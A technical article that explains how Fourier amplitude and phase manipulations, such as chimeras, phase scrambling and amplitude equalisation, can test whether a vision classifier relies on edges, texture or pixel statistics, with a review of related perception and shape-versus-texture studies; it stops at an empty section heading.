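# Testing whether a vision model relies on edges or on simple pixel statistics, using images with altered Fourier amplitude and phase

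## What amplitude and phase are, and why edges depend on phase

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Most photographs contain more than one clue to the right name. A zebra has an outline, made of edges in particular places, and stripes of a typical width, which create a typical relation between the brightness of pixels a short distance apart. A trained model may use the outline, the stripes or a mixture of both, and its score on ordinary photographs cannot be used to tell which, because the two occur together there.

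The Fourier transform can separate an image's edges from its simple pixel statistics. It rewrites the image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a shift (its phase). The amplitudes determine how strongly pairs of pixels are correlated, and edges fall where the phases make the waves line up. An experimenter can therefore change either the amplitudes or the phases, keep the other set fixed, and see how the model's answers change. Crystallographers, signal engineers and perceptual psychologists worked out these manipulations from the 1960s onward, long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

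### An image as a sum of waves

A grey-scale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids. Any image, such as a face or a page of text, equals a sum of simpler patterns, each made only of parallel stripes that brighten and darken smoothly. Four things describe each pattern: how many stripes fit across the frame (the spatial frequency), which way they run, how strong the contrast is between the bright and dark stripes, and where the bright stripes sit.

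For an image f(x,y) that is M pixels wide and N pixels high, the discrete Fourier transform is

F(u,v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) exp(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)).

The whole numbers u and v count the cycles that a wave completes across the width and down the height. The formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by that wave and adds up the products, which measures how much of the wave the image contains. Since the crests could sit anywhere, one ordinary number cannot record the result. F(u,v) is a complex number, with a length and an angle:

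F(u,v) = A(u,v) exp(iφ(u,v)).

The length A(u,v) is the amplitude and the angle φ(u,v) is the phase. All the lengths together make up the amplitude spectrum, all the angles the phase spectrum. Running the sum the other way returns the original image exactly:

f(x,y) = (1/MN) Σᵤ Σᵥ A(u,v) exp(i[2π(ux/M + vy/N) + φ(u,v)]).

Because brightness values are real, the amplitude at (−u,−v) equals the amplitude at (u,v), and the phase at (−u,−v) is the negative of the phase at (u,v) (Galerne, 2022, *Random fields for texture synthesis*). The imaginary parts of the two terms therefore cancel, and the terms add up to a single cosine wave. Changing the wave's phase by 90 degrees shifts it by a quarter of its period, and changing it by 180 degrees swaps its crests and troughs. The term at frequency zero is constant across the image and represents the mean brightness.

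A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 brightness values. Its Fourier transform has about 25,000 amplitudes and about 25,000 phases, so it has the same number of values as the image and contains the same information.

### What the amplitudes determine

Shifting the whole picture a pixels to the right and b pixels down, with pixels that leave one side re-entering at the opposite side, multiplies every F(u,v) by exp(−2πi(ua/M + vb/N)). This factor has magnitude one, so the amplitudes stay the same, while each phase changes by an amount proportional to the wave's frequency. If the shift moves a cat from the left corner to the right corner, the amplitude spectrum is identical before and after, so it holds no information about position.

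What it does hold is the autocorrelation. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, define this as the average product of the intensities at two locations, as a function of the displacement between them:

C(a,b) = (1/MN) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) f(x+a, y+b).

If C is large for a displacement of one pixel, neighbours tend to be alike; if it rises again at a displacement of twelve pixels, something in the image repeats every twelve pixels. Taking the Fourier transform of C turns one copy of f into F(u,v) and the other into its mirror twin, the same number with the sign of its phase reversed. The product is

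A(u,v) exp(iφ(u,v)) · A(u,v) exp(−iφ(u,v)) / MN = A(u,v)² / MN.

The phases cancel in the autocorrelation, so it contains the same information as the squared amplitude spectrum, also called the power spectrum. Each can be computed from the other, and neither depends on phase.

Statisticians classify such measures by how many pixels they consider at once. First-order statistics describe single pixels through the histogram of brightness values. Second-order statistics describe pairs of pixels through the autocorrelation, which determines the Fourier amplitudes. These two are the low-order pixel statistics, and those that involve three or more pixels jointly are higher-order. Many different images can share the same amplitude spectrum, but Thomson and Foster (1997), in *Role of second- and third-order statistics in the discriminability of natural images*, cite a proof that the complete third-order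 statistics of an image of limited extent determine it uniquely, except for its position in the frame.

The amplitudes fix only the mean and variance of the histogram; its shape also depends on the phases. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, made all amplitudes equal and then measured the histogram's kurtosis, which describes how heavy its tails are. The kurtosis was always positive for natural photographs and fell close to zero when the phases were randomized. Changing the phases therefore normally alters a first-order statistic as well as the edges.

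The other qualification concerns collections of images. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and phases determine only the higher-order ones when the images are translation-invariant, meaning that their statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. Patches of cloth or gravel come close to this, but holiday photographs have the sky at the top, so their phases also hold simple facts, such as that the top of the image is brighter than the bottom.

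### An edge built from waves

A square wave, which jumps between dark and bright at regular intervals, is the plainest image with edges in it. It is the sum of a sine wave and its odd harmonics (waves with three, five, seven times the frequency), each weaker in proportion:

s(x) = sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + (1/7) sin 7x + …

The first term alone rises and falls gradually. Adding the others flattens the top and steepens the sides, because every wave is rising as it crosses zero at x = 0. The wave (1/k) sin kx has slope cos kx, which equals 1 at x = 0 for every k, so fifty waves give a slope of 50 there and a hundred give 100. With enough waves, the jump can be made as sharp as one likes. Away from the jumps, the slopes nearly cancel, and the curve stays close to a plateau of about 0.79.

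Adding a different random shift to each of the fifty waves, while keeping their amplitudes the same, replaces the edge with an irregular ripple. The slope at any point is still a sum of fifty cosines, but they no longer line up. Some are positive and some negative, so the typical size of the total is the square root of 50/2, or 5, everywhere, including at x = 0. The mean squared slope over a whole cycle is 25 for both curves because it depends only on the amplitudes. Randomizing the phases spreads the steepness evenly over the line instead of concentrating it at two points in each cycle.

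Shifting every wave by the same angle has a different effect. *Image Features from Phase Congruency* (Kovesi, 1999) shows this by increasing the angle from 0 to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the sines have become cosines, which all peak at x = 0. With fifty waves, their sum there is about 2.9, and the step has become a thin bright line. The waves still have the same phase as each other at that point, though it differs from their original phase, and viewers still see a feature there.

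Morrone and Owens (1987), in *Feature detection from local energy*, made this agreement the definition of a feature. On their account edges, shadows and bars always occur at points of maximum phase congruency, and the angle of agreement determines which of them it is. If φₙ(x) is the angle that the nth wave has reached at point x, and Aₙ its amplitude, then

PC(x) = max over θ of Σ Aₙ cos(φₙ(x) − θ) / Σ Aₙ.

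Kovesi describes phase congruency geometrically. Each wave is an arrow of length Aₙ pointing in direction φₙ(x), and the arrows are laid head to tail. Congruency is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. It is 1 when all the arrows point the same way and near 0 when their directions vary widely. Doubling the contrast doubles both distances, so the ratio stays the same. Kovesi points out that a single wave scores 1 everywhere, although it has no edges, because a path made of one arrow is always straight. High congruency therefore marks a feature only where a broad range of frequencies contributes.

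The same holds in two dimensions for real photographs. Simoncelli and Olshausen generated random noise whose amplitudes fall with frequency as they do in a photograph, and the noise had no edges or contours. They also took a real photograph and flattened its amplitude spectrum, which removes the correlations between pairs of pixels. The photograph's lines and edges were still clearly visible.

### Oppenheim and Lim's demonstrations

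The best-known evidence that phase dominates what people see comes from *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981), which collects similar observations from several fields and adds its own pictures. Oppenheim and Lim first kept a photograph's phases and set every amplitude to one. The result looks like a sharpened, noisy version of the photograph, and a viewer can still pick out much of its content. When they instead kept the amplitudes and set every phase to zero, the result no longer resembled the photograph at all. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (Oppenheim, Lim, Kopec and colleagues, 1979) describes such a picture as a small bright region near the origin on a dark background. The bright region appears there because every wave crests at the origin when all phases are zero.

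Photographs do not normally have an amplitude of one at every frequency, so Oppenheim and Lim also tried more typical amplitudes. They averaged the amplitude spectra of five largely unrelated pictures and combined the average with the original picture's phases. The result looked clearer and more natural than the phase-only version.

Then they took two photographs and combined the phase of each with the amplitude of the other. Each of the resulting chimeras looks more like its phase donor than its amplitude donor. Ricci and colleagues repeated the exchange with a bird and a snake and got what they call noisy versions of the phase donor. *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images* (2003) uses a flower and a tank.

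Oppenheim and Lim found the same effect in a speech recording. The sentence "Line up at the screen door" stayed intelligible from phase alone but became unintelligible from amplitude alone. They also reprinted 1961 results by the crystallographer Srinivasan, who had computed maps of a molecule from its correct phases and either amplitudes in shuffled order or those of a completely different molecule. The atoms still appeared in roughly the right places.

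These demonstrations were judged by eye on a handful of examples, and nobody counted how many viewers recognised which image. They do make the effect hard to doubt, but it is harder to explain why it occurs.

Oppenheim and Lim thought that much of what makes a picture intelligible is the location of events, such as lines and points, and that phase reflects location. In the simple case of the sliding cat, moving the cat changes only the phases. Oppenheim and Lim also argued that a filter that multiplies amplitudes and leaves phases alone replaces each sharp event with a small blob or ripple centred on the same spot, so edges may blur or sharpen but don't move.

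Another argument applies specifically to phase-only images, in which every amplitude is set to one by dividing it by itself. Photographs have large amplitudes at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies, so the division boosts fine detail, including edges. Oppenheim and Lim offered this explanation but doubted it, because dividing by an image's own spectrum can remove essential features peculiar to that image. For example, an image whose phases are all zero becomes a single bright point, and a steadily held vowel loses the resonances that identify it. Oppenheim and Lim proposed that phase alone is enough when the amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", without tall isolated peaks, but conceded that none of the justifications was general or conclusive.

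### When phase alone fixes the image

Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980) proved in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase* that some signals are determined by their phases alone, up to an overall scale factor. The theorem applies to a finite row of pixels if the polynomial whose coefficients are the pixels' brightness values has no roots on the unit circle (the complex numbers of length one) and no two roots that are reciprocals of each other.

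To prove this, suppose two such rows, x and y, have the same phases. Convolving x with y reversed multiplies their polynomials and subtracts y's phases from x's. The result has zero phase, so it is symmetrical, and the roots of a symmetrical sequence come in reciprocal pairs. Those roots are the roots of x together with the reciprocals of the roots of y. Since x has no reciprocal pairs of its own, the reciprocal of each root of x must be among the reciprocals from y, so each root of x is also a root of y. The two polynomials therefore share all their roots and can differ only by a constant factor.

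Oppenheim and Lim report that the result extends to images if the polynomial, now in two variables, has no symmetrical factors. Their reconstruction procedure starts from a guess, then repeatedly imposes the known phases and sets everything outside the picture frame to zero. After 50 rounds, a reconstructed picture of 128 by 128 pixels was indistinguishable by eye from the original.

An experimenter can combine a picture's phases with any amplitudes to make a chimera, because in a transform of the picture's own size the phases don't constrain the amplitudes. The phases determine the picture only when the transform is sampled more finely. Recovering a row of N pixels takes N − 1 phases, and the ordinary transform of that row supplies only about half as many. The reconstruction for images therefore uses a transform of twice the width and height, with blank space around the picture.

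### Why photographs suit the exchange, and which images do not

A chimera with the phases of picture 1 and the amplitudes of picture 2 is a filtered version of picture 1, with each wave multiplied by the ratio of the two pictures' amplitudes, A₂/A₁. The more this ratio varies from wave to wave, the more the exchange distorts picture 1. For two photographs it mostly varies little, because their amplitude spectra are very similar.

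The amplitude of a typical photograph falls roughly as 1/frequency, so its power falls roughly as 1/frequency². *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the first reports of this to 1987. Thomson and Foster measured 82 images, including close-ups and textures, and found that a power law fitted every one well. The exponents for the power ranged from 1.57 to 3.10, with a mean of 2.38. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives an exponent of 2.46 and an almost perfect fit for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that when Ruderman reduced a set of woodland photographs to pure black and white, the small correction to the exponent only went from 0.19 to 0.20.

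Why the power spectra of natural images follow a power law is still debated. Simoncelli and Olshausen list several possible explanations. One is that scenes may look statistically the same from near and far, which would require a power law because no other curve keeps its shape under rescaling. Another is that edges by themselves have a 1/frequency² power spectrum. A third derives the law from the sizes and distances of the objects in a scene.

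The effect of swapping two photographs' amplitude spectra depends on how much the spectra differ. If both are near the average, the ratio A₂/A₁ is roughly flat, with small irregular changes between frequencies that add noise to the picture. Between the two extremes in Thomson and Foster's set, the ratio would change about 34-fold from 1 cycle per image to 100, heavily sharpening one chimera and heavily blurring the other. Even that change is smooth, and phase-only pictures show that viewers can cope with a larger one. The similarity of the spectra is therefore probably not the whole reason the phase donor remains recognisable, but it makes the usual demonstration a lenient test. Replacing one photograph's amplitudes with nearly identical ones shows little about what would happen if they were very different.

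*Amplitude swapping*, a demonstration page for the ImagePhaseCongruency software package, notes that phase generally dominates, but that amplitude can dominate in textures whose amplitudes are concentrated at a few frequencies. Woven cloth is such a texture. When cloth supplies the amplitudes and a photograph supplies the phases, the chimera consists almost entirely of the cloth's few strong waves. The photograph's phases shift each of these waves, but there are too few to form an outline, so the result still looks like a weave. When cloth supplies the phases instead, phase still doesn't dominate, because most of the cloth's phases belong to waves too weak to have mattered in the cloth, and they shift the photograph's waves almost at random.

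Some textures without any regular pattern also keep their appearance when their phases change. In *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) produce new samples of a texture by replacing all its phases with random ones. This works for what they call micro-textures, which are completely characterised by their amplitudes. The effect of phase also depends on the scale of the operation. When experimenters exchange spectra within small patches instead of across the whole image, the result can look more like the image that supplied the amplitudes than the one that supplied the phases.

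### The audit question

Oppenheim and Lim tested on themselves whether changing an image's amplitude or its phase changes what a viewer sees, and an auditor can test a trained vision model the same way. Swapping spectra between two images works well for this because the images can come from different classes, so the predicted class shows whether the model relied on phase or amplitude. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) scores classifiers this way, counting how often the prediction matches the class of the image that supplied the phase and how often it matches the class of the one that supplied the amplitude. The result can't be assumed to match human perception, because the amplitude spectra of photographs are similar but not identical, and a network trained on a million labelled pictures may have learned to rely on differences that no viewer would notice.

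## Choosing images that can separate the possible explanations

A classifier that assigns most chimeras to the phase donor has used something that depends on phase. In an image of a zebra, that could be the outline, the sharp borders of the stripes or the hairs of the mane. To find out which of these the classifier used, an auditor needs to list the possible explanations and choose images for which they predict different answers.

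### Four things a model might rely on

The simplest explanation is that the model relies on the histogram of pixel values and on colour. Many photographs of ships contain a lot of blue and many photographs of frogs a lot of green, and a model can use this without any information about where the pixels are. How much colour matters depends on the subject. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, converted images to greyscale and found that accuracy fell only a little for networks trained on everyday photographs but substantially on most of the medical image sets.

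A model could also use the global amplitude spectrum. Streets of tall buildings, for example, have a lot of contrast in the horizontal and vertical directions.

Local texture and the arrangement of edges into contours are harder to define. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call an image region a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, so a photograph packed with bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that a texture can look the same after its local features have shifted, whereas shape depends on the precise arrangement of the parts. For example, moving the eyes below the mouth in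 an image of a face changes the face's shape but not its skin texture.

### Six kinds of image and what each candidate predicts

The table gives the prediction for a model that relies on only one candidate. "Holds" means accuracy stays near its level on intact images. Real models probably mix the candidates, so their results should fall between the entries.

| Image | Keeps | Destroys | Histogram and colour | Amplitude spectrum | Local texture | Contours |
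|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Everything | Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Fully phase-scrambled | Amplitudes; mean and variance of pixel values | Edges, contours, most textures, shape of the histogram | Falls, unless mean colour and contrast are enough | Holds | Collapses, except for a few textures | Collapses |
| Chimera | Phases of one picture, amplitudes of another | The original pairing of phases and amplitudes | Mostly amplitude donor | Amplitude donor | Mostly phase donor | Phase donor |
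| Amplitude-equalised | Each image's own phases; a typical photographic spectrum | Differences in amplitude, mean and contrast between images | Falls | Drops to chance | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Flat-amplitude (whitened) | Each image's own phases | All correlations between pairs of pixels | Falls | Drops to chance | Falls somewhat | Holds, if the model tolerates odd-looking images |
| Scrambled within patches | Position and amplitudes of each patch | Edges inside patches and lines that cross them | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Falls, less than under full scrambling | Falls; a blocky layout remains |

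The colour and amplitude explanations predict similar results in most rows because the amplitudes include the mean of each colour channel and determine its variance. A model that only measured average colour would therefore assign chimeras to the amplitude donor. Using greyscale images with equal mean and contrast removes most of this ambiguity.

Amplitude equalisation and whitening both give every image in the set identical amplitudes, so a model that used only amplitude would perform at chance. Equalised images have the spectrum of an average photograph. Whitening sets every amplitude to one, as *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) does for its phase-only images, and this greatly strengthens the fine detail. A model may therefore fail on whitened images merely because its training included nothing like them. That explanation is less plausible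 for equalised images, so they are the better test of whether a model needs amplitude differences, although success on whitened images is more impressive.

The local texture and contour explanations predict nearly the same result in every row except the last, where their predictions differ only in degree. This overlap is the main weakness of Fourier images, and it comes from the nature of texture.

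### Why texture is not amplitude

Amplitude and phase do not correspond exactly to texture and shape, so not every chimera tests texture against shape. A similar view to that simple correspondence is common, however. Yıldırım notes that researchers in domain adaptation, who train a model on one kind of image for use on another, treat the amplitude spectrum as "style" and the phase spectrum as "content". They exchange amplitudes to make a picture from one collection resemble those from another.

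Two textures can have the same amplitude spectrum and still look different. Claiming that amplitude determines texture amounts to saying that pairwise statistics are enough, which the vision scientist Bela Julesz once proposed, at least for textures that people see at a glance. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, recount how Julesz then disproved the idea with pairs of textures that looked different although their second-order statistics, and in some cases their third-order statistics, were identical. Yellott later made two visibly different textures whose autocorrelations match exactly in the finite images themselves, so their amplitude spectra are also the same.

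(Julesz's third-order pairs do not contradict the theorem that third-order statistics determine an image up to its position. The theorem concerns a single finite image. Julesz's textures share statistics only on average, over all the images that the same random process could generate.)

Portilla and Simoncelli investigated what else a texture needs by trying to rebuild textures from measurements. Their program measures a set of statistics in a photograph of, say, a brick wall, then adjusts white noise until it has the same statistics. If the result doesn't look like bricks, the set is missing something. A success proves less, because the same set might fail on another texture.

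The measurements come from filters at four scales and four orientations, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and direction at every location. Together they make 710 numbers:

- 17 describe the distribution of values in the image and in filtered versions of it.
- 125 are autocorrelations of the image at several levels of blur, which hold much the same information as the amplitude spectrum.
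- 472 describe how the strengths of filter responses vary together across neighbouring positions, orientations and scales.
- 96 compare the phases of responses at adjacent scales.

Portilla and Simoncelli removed each group in turn and found textures that the program could no longer reproduce. Without the autocorrelations, it failed to reproduce periodic patterns and long-range structure. Without the correlations between response strengths, high-contrast points no longer lined up along edges. Without the phase comparisons, surfaces looked flat and shadows lost their detail. They judged the results by eye, and they say that many individual textures need far fewer numbers. Still, the experiment shows that the amplitude spectrum of bark leaves out most of what gives bark its appearance.

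Phase scrambling keeps a texture's autocorrelations but resets its other statistical relations to those of random noise with the same spectrum. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compares textures synthesised from Portilla and Simoncelli's full set of statistics to noise with the same average spectrum, and notes that the noise largely lacks the textures' edges, lines and contours. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, respond equally to both on average. Neurons in the next area, V2, respond more strongly to the textures, according to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*.

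The exceptions are the micro-textures that Galerne and colleagues could resample by randomising phases. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) reports that this works extremely well for tissues and for granular materials without geometric structure, and fails for textures with visible structure. Whether a material is a micro-texture can depend on how it is photographed. According to *VibrantLeaves* (2025), a micro-texture arises when the repeated elements become smaller than a pixel, so the image no longer resolves them individually. Scrambling the phases ruins a photograph of gravel taken from a few centimetres away, where the pebbles have visible edges, but may leave one taken from a rooftop looking much the same. Shrinking photographs to the 224 by 224 pixels that many classifiers accept also brings some textures closer to being micro-textures.

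### What a collapse under scrambling rules out

Global phase scrambling therefore destroys contours and most textures together. If a model's accuracy falls to chance on scrambled images, the amplitude spectrum alone was not enough for it to classify them. But we would expect the same result from a model that relied entirely on fur, feathers and printed text.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that divide an image into small overlapping windows, measure the evidence for each class in every window separately, and average it. The average ignores where each window was, so a BagNet cannot use any arrangement larger than a window. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With windows of 17 by 17 pixels,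 the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Brendel and Bethge also looked at which windows provided the evidence. The network identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. It recognised a fish called the tench largely by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Scrambling the phases of the whole image would erase the beaks, letters and fingers, so a BagNet would presumably do very badly on it. An auditor would be wrong to take this as a sign of shape recognition, because the network cannot represent the shape of anything larger than a window.

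Ordinary networks can classify many images from texture without contours. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a standard classifier, on images that an algorithm had "texturised" by keeping the statistics of local features but scattering the features around the frame. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the texturised ones, many of which people found very hard to recognise. Texturised images keep the local edges that phase scrambling removes, so they can reveal a reliance on texture that scrambled images would hide.

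A collapse in accuracy on scrambled images doesn't prove that a model ignores amplitude either, because the model may need both amplitude and other cues. Scrambling tests whether the amplitudes are sufficient, while equalisation tests whether differences between them are necessary, so the two conditions are best used together. A model that fails on scrambled images but does as well as before on equalised ones relies little on amplitude. A model that fails on both may depend on a combination of cues, or it may fail because the images look unfamiliar.

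The choice of classes also matters. If all of them have nearly the same amplitude spectrum, scrambled images contain nothing that distinguishes the classes, and even a model that relied on amplitude would fail.

### Exchanging and scrambling spectra within patches

So far, phase and amplitude have referred to waves that span the whole image. If the image is divided into patches and each is transformed separately, they describe waves within each patch instead. Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991), in *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, exchanged spectra between photographs patch by patch. With patches that were large compared with the image, the result looked like the phase donor, as in Oppenheim and Lim's chimeras, but with small enough patches it looked like the amplitude donor.

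A one-pixel patch shows why this had to happen at some point. It has a single Fourier coefficient, whose amplitude is the pixel's brightness and whose phase is zero, so exchanging the amplitudes of all such patches exchanges the pictures. Slightly larger patches behave similarly, because each patch stays in its place in the grid and its amplitudes record the strength and direction of the picture's contrast there. New phases can move a wave by at most half its period. In a patch 16 pixels wide, that is at most 8 pixels, under 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image, whereas a wave that spans the whole image can move by 112 pixels. The outline of the amplitude donor therefore remains visible as a chain of high-contrast patches.

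Morgan and colleagues checked whether the mean brightness of the patches explained the effect and concluded that it did not fully explain it. Blurring the photographs beforehand made amplitude even more dominant. They distinguish the position of each patch, which they call its "local sign", from the texture inside it, which depends more on amplitude than on phase. In their view, phase dominates the global transform because only phase in it specifies where features are.

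This matters because most neural networks start from small regions. Convolutional networks pass small filters, often 3 or 7 pixels wide, over the image and record the response at each position. Vision transformers, the other common design, typically cut a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They do this to save computation, which grows with the square of the number of elements when every element is compared with every other. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) suggests that the patches themselves may account for part of these models' success.

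A network of either kind can thus recover an outline from the strengths and positions of local responses, without tracking the phase within each region. In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, Guth, Zarka and Mallat built networks around localised filters and found that those that discarded the phases of the filter responses could match the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. Networks that kept the phases and suppressed weak amplitudes did significantly worse. A network that discards local phases can still depend strongly on phase in the global test, because changing the global phases changes where the local responses are strong. An auditor who finds that a model follows the phase donor can therefore conclude that the location of features matters to the model, but not that the model uses phases in its internal calculations.

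Scrambling phases separately within patches of an image is also useful. Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, showed 20 people images of bottles, faces and houses while recording their brains' electrical activity. The experimenters left some images intact and scrambled the phases of others, either across the whole frame or separately in each cell of an 8 by 8 grid. Neither kind of scrambled image contained a recognisable object.

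The three categories produced different activity in every condition, which suggests that the visual system can detect differences in their amplitude spectra. For globally scrambled images, the differences lasted from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after the image appeared. For locally scrambled images, they lasted from about 80 milliseconds to between 400 and 500 milliseconds, and for intact images until at least 800 milliseconds. The response to locally scrambled images was also closer to the response to intact images than the response to globally scrambled images was, probably because local scrambling preserves the rough layout. These objects stood on a plain grey background, and a cell of uniform grey stays grey when its phases change, so a blocky silhouette remained. In a cluttered photograph, much less of the object's outline would survive.

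In a model audit, the difference in accuracy between global and local scrambling indicates how much the model gains from coarse layout and from local variation in amplitude. This difference depends on patch size, since scrambling one-pixel patches changes nothing and scrambling a patch as large as the frame is the same as global scrambling. Results from a single patch size are therefore hard to interpret, and testing several sizes is more informative.

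### Putting texture and shape in conflict

A chimera cannot combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, because the wrinkles in the skin depend on phase just as the outline does, so both come mainly from the phase donor. Geirhos and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 with style transfer. This technique adjusts an image until its content, as measured inside a neural network, matches one picture and the correlations between the network's filters match another. Those correlations capture relationships among many pixels, not just pairs, so they can describe elephant skin.

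Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images to make 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The full study included eight other experiments and involved 97 people and 48,560 trials in total.

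Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a clue, raised its share of shape answers to 81%, so its architecture alone did not determine its preference for texture. All four networks date from 2015 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe current models.

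The score leaves out every answer that matched neither cue. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels instead of only the 16 categories, the networks named the correct shape for an average of 4% of the images and the correct texture for 21%, so about 75% of answers matched neither. They also point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the second model is far better at using both cues. People had trouble with the textures too. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. A follow rate for chimeras can also hide a model's failure to recognize either cue if an auditor reports it without the share of answers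 that matched neither donor.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the design of the cue-conflict test. First, the texture in the images included colour and pieces of local shape. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so networks that add up evidence across the whole image had more texture than shape to use. Third, the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have led people to choose by shape when they were unsure.

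They also questioned what the test measures, because a model may follow a cue in a conflict simply because it is conspicuous, even if the model depends more on another cue for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the images. The table gives selected results as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

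| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

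Disrupting local shape hurt every observer's performance the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

The results agree with Brendel and Bethge's more than the papers' titles suggest. A beak or a row of typewriter keys is a small shape, and a network that detects such shapes but ignores their arrangement would also fail under fine shuffling. The cells of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a BagNet's 33-pixel window fits inside one at only 25 of 1,369 positions, and about 98% of the windows would contain a seam. The seams may also confuse a model, and Burgert and colleagues list such artefacts among the limitations of their method. The loss under fine shuffling is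 therefore good evidence that networks need intact local structure, but weak evidence that they use the outlines of whole objects.

A further difficulty is that shuffling and smoothing may remove different amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of filter measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an operation is then

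SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories remain as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues disrupted shape by warping the image, which avoids seams, and reduced texture with a Gaussian blur. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which points back to texture.

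This does not settle the dispute, because the correction depends on which measurements define the damage, and Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models and images they used. Blur is also a crude way to remove texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that a Gaussian blur preserved 66% of an image's edge structure, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Gaussian blur weakens the amplitudes of high-frequency Fourier components and leaves their phases almost unchanged. A model that fails on blurred photographs may have needed fine texture, sharp edges or the usual amount of high-frequency contrast.

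Cue-conflict images and shuffled images can separate texture from contours, which exchanging global spectra cannot do, but they are less precise than Fourier images. An auditor can state exactly which numbers phase scrambling preserves, whereas what style transfer preserves depends on the network that performs it, and Kim and colleagues found that its textures still contained traces of shape. It is sensible to use Fourier images first, to establish whether amplitude matters, and to add texturised or shuffled images if the model turns out to depend on phase. Fourier images can also test either preference or reliance. Chimeras measure which cue the model follows when amplitude and phase conflict, while scrambling and equalisation measure what the model loses when one of them is missing. A model can follow the phase donor in nearly every chimera and still lose accuracy when equalisation removes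 the amplitude differences.

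## Making the images and checking them

An auditor's conclusions from Fourier images depend on the images having exact properties, such as a scrambled photograph having the same amplitudes as the original. Cropping, clipping and saving can change these properties while the image looks much the same, so the auditor has to measure the finished files as well as follow the right procedure.

### The procedure in order

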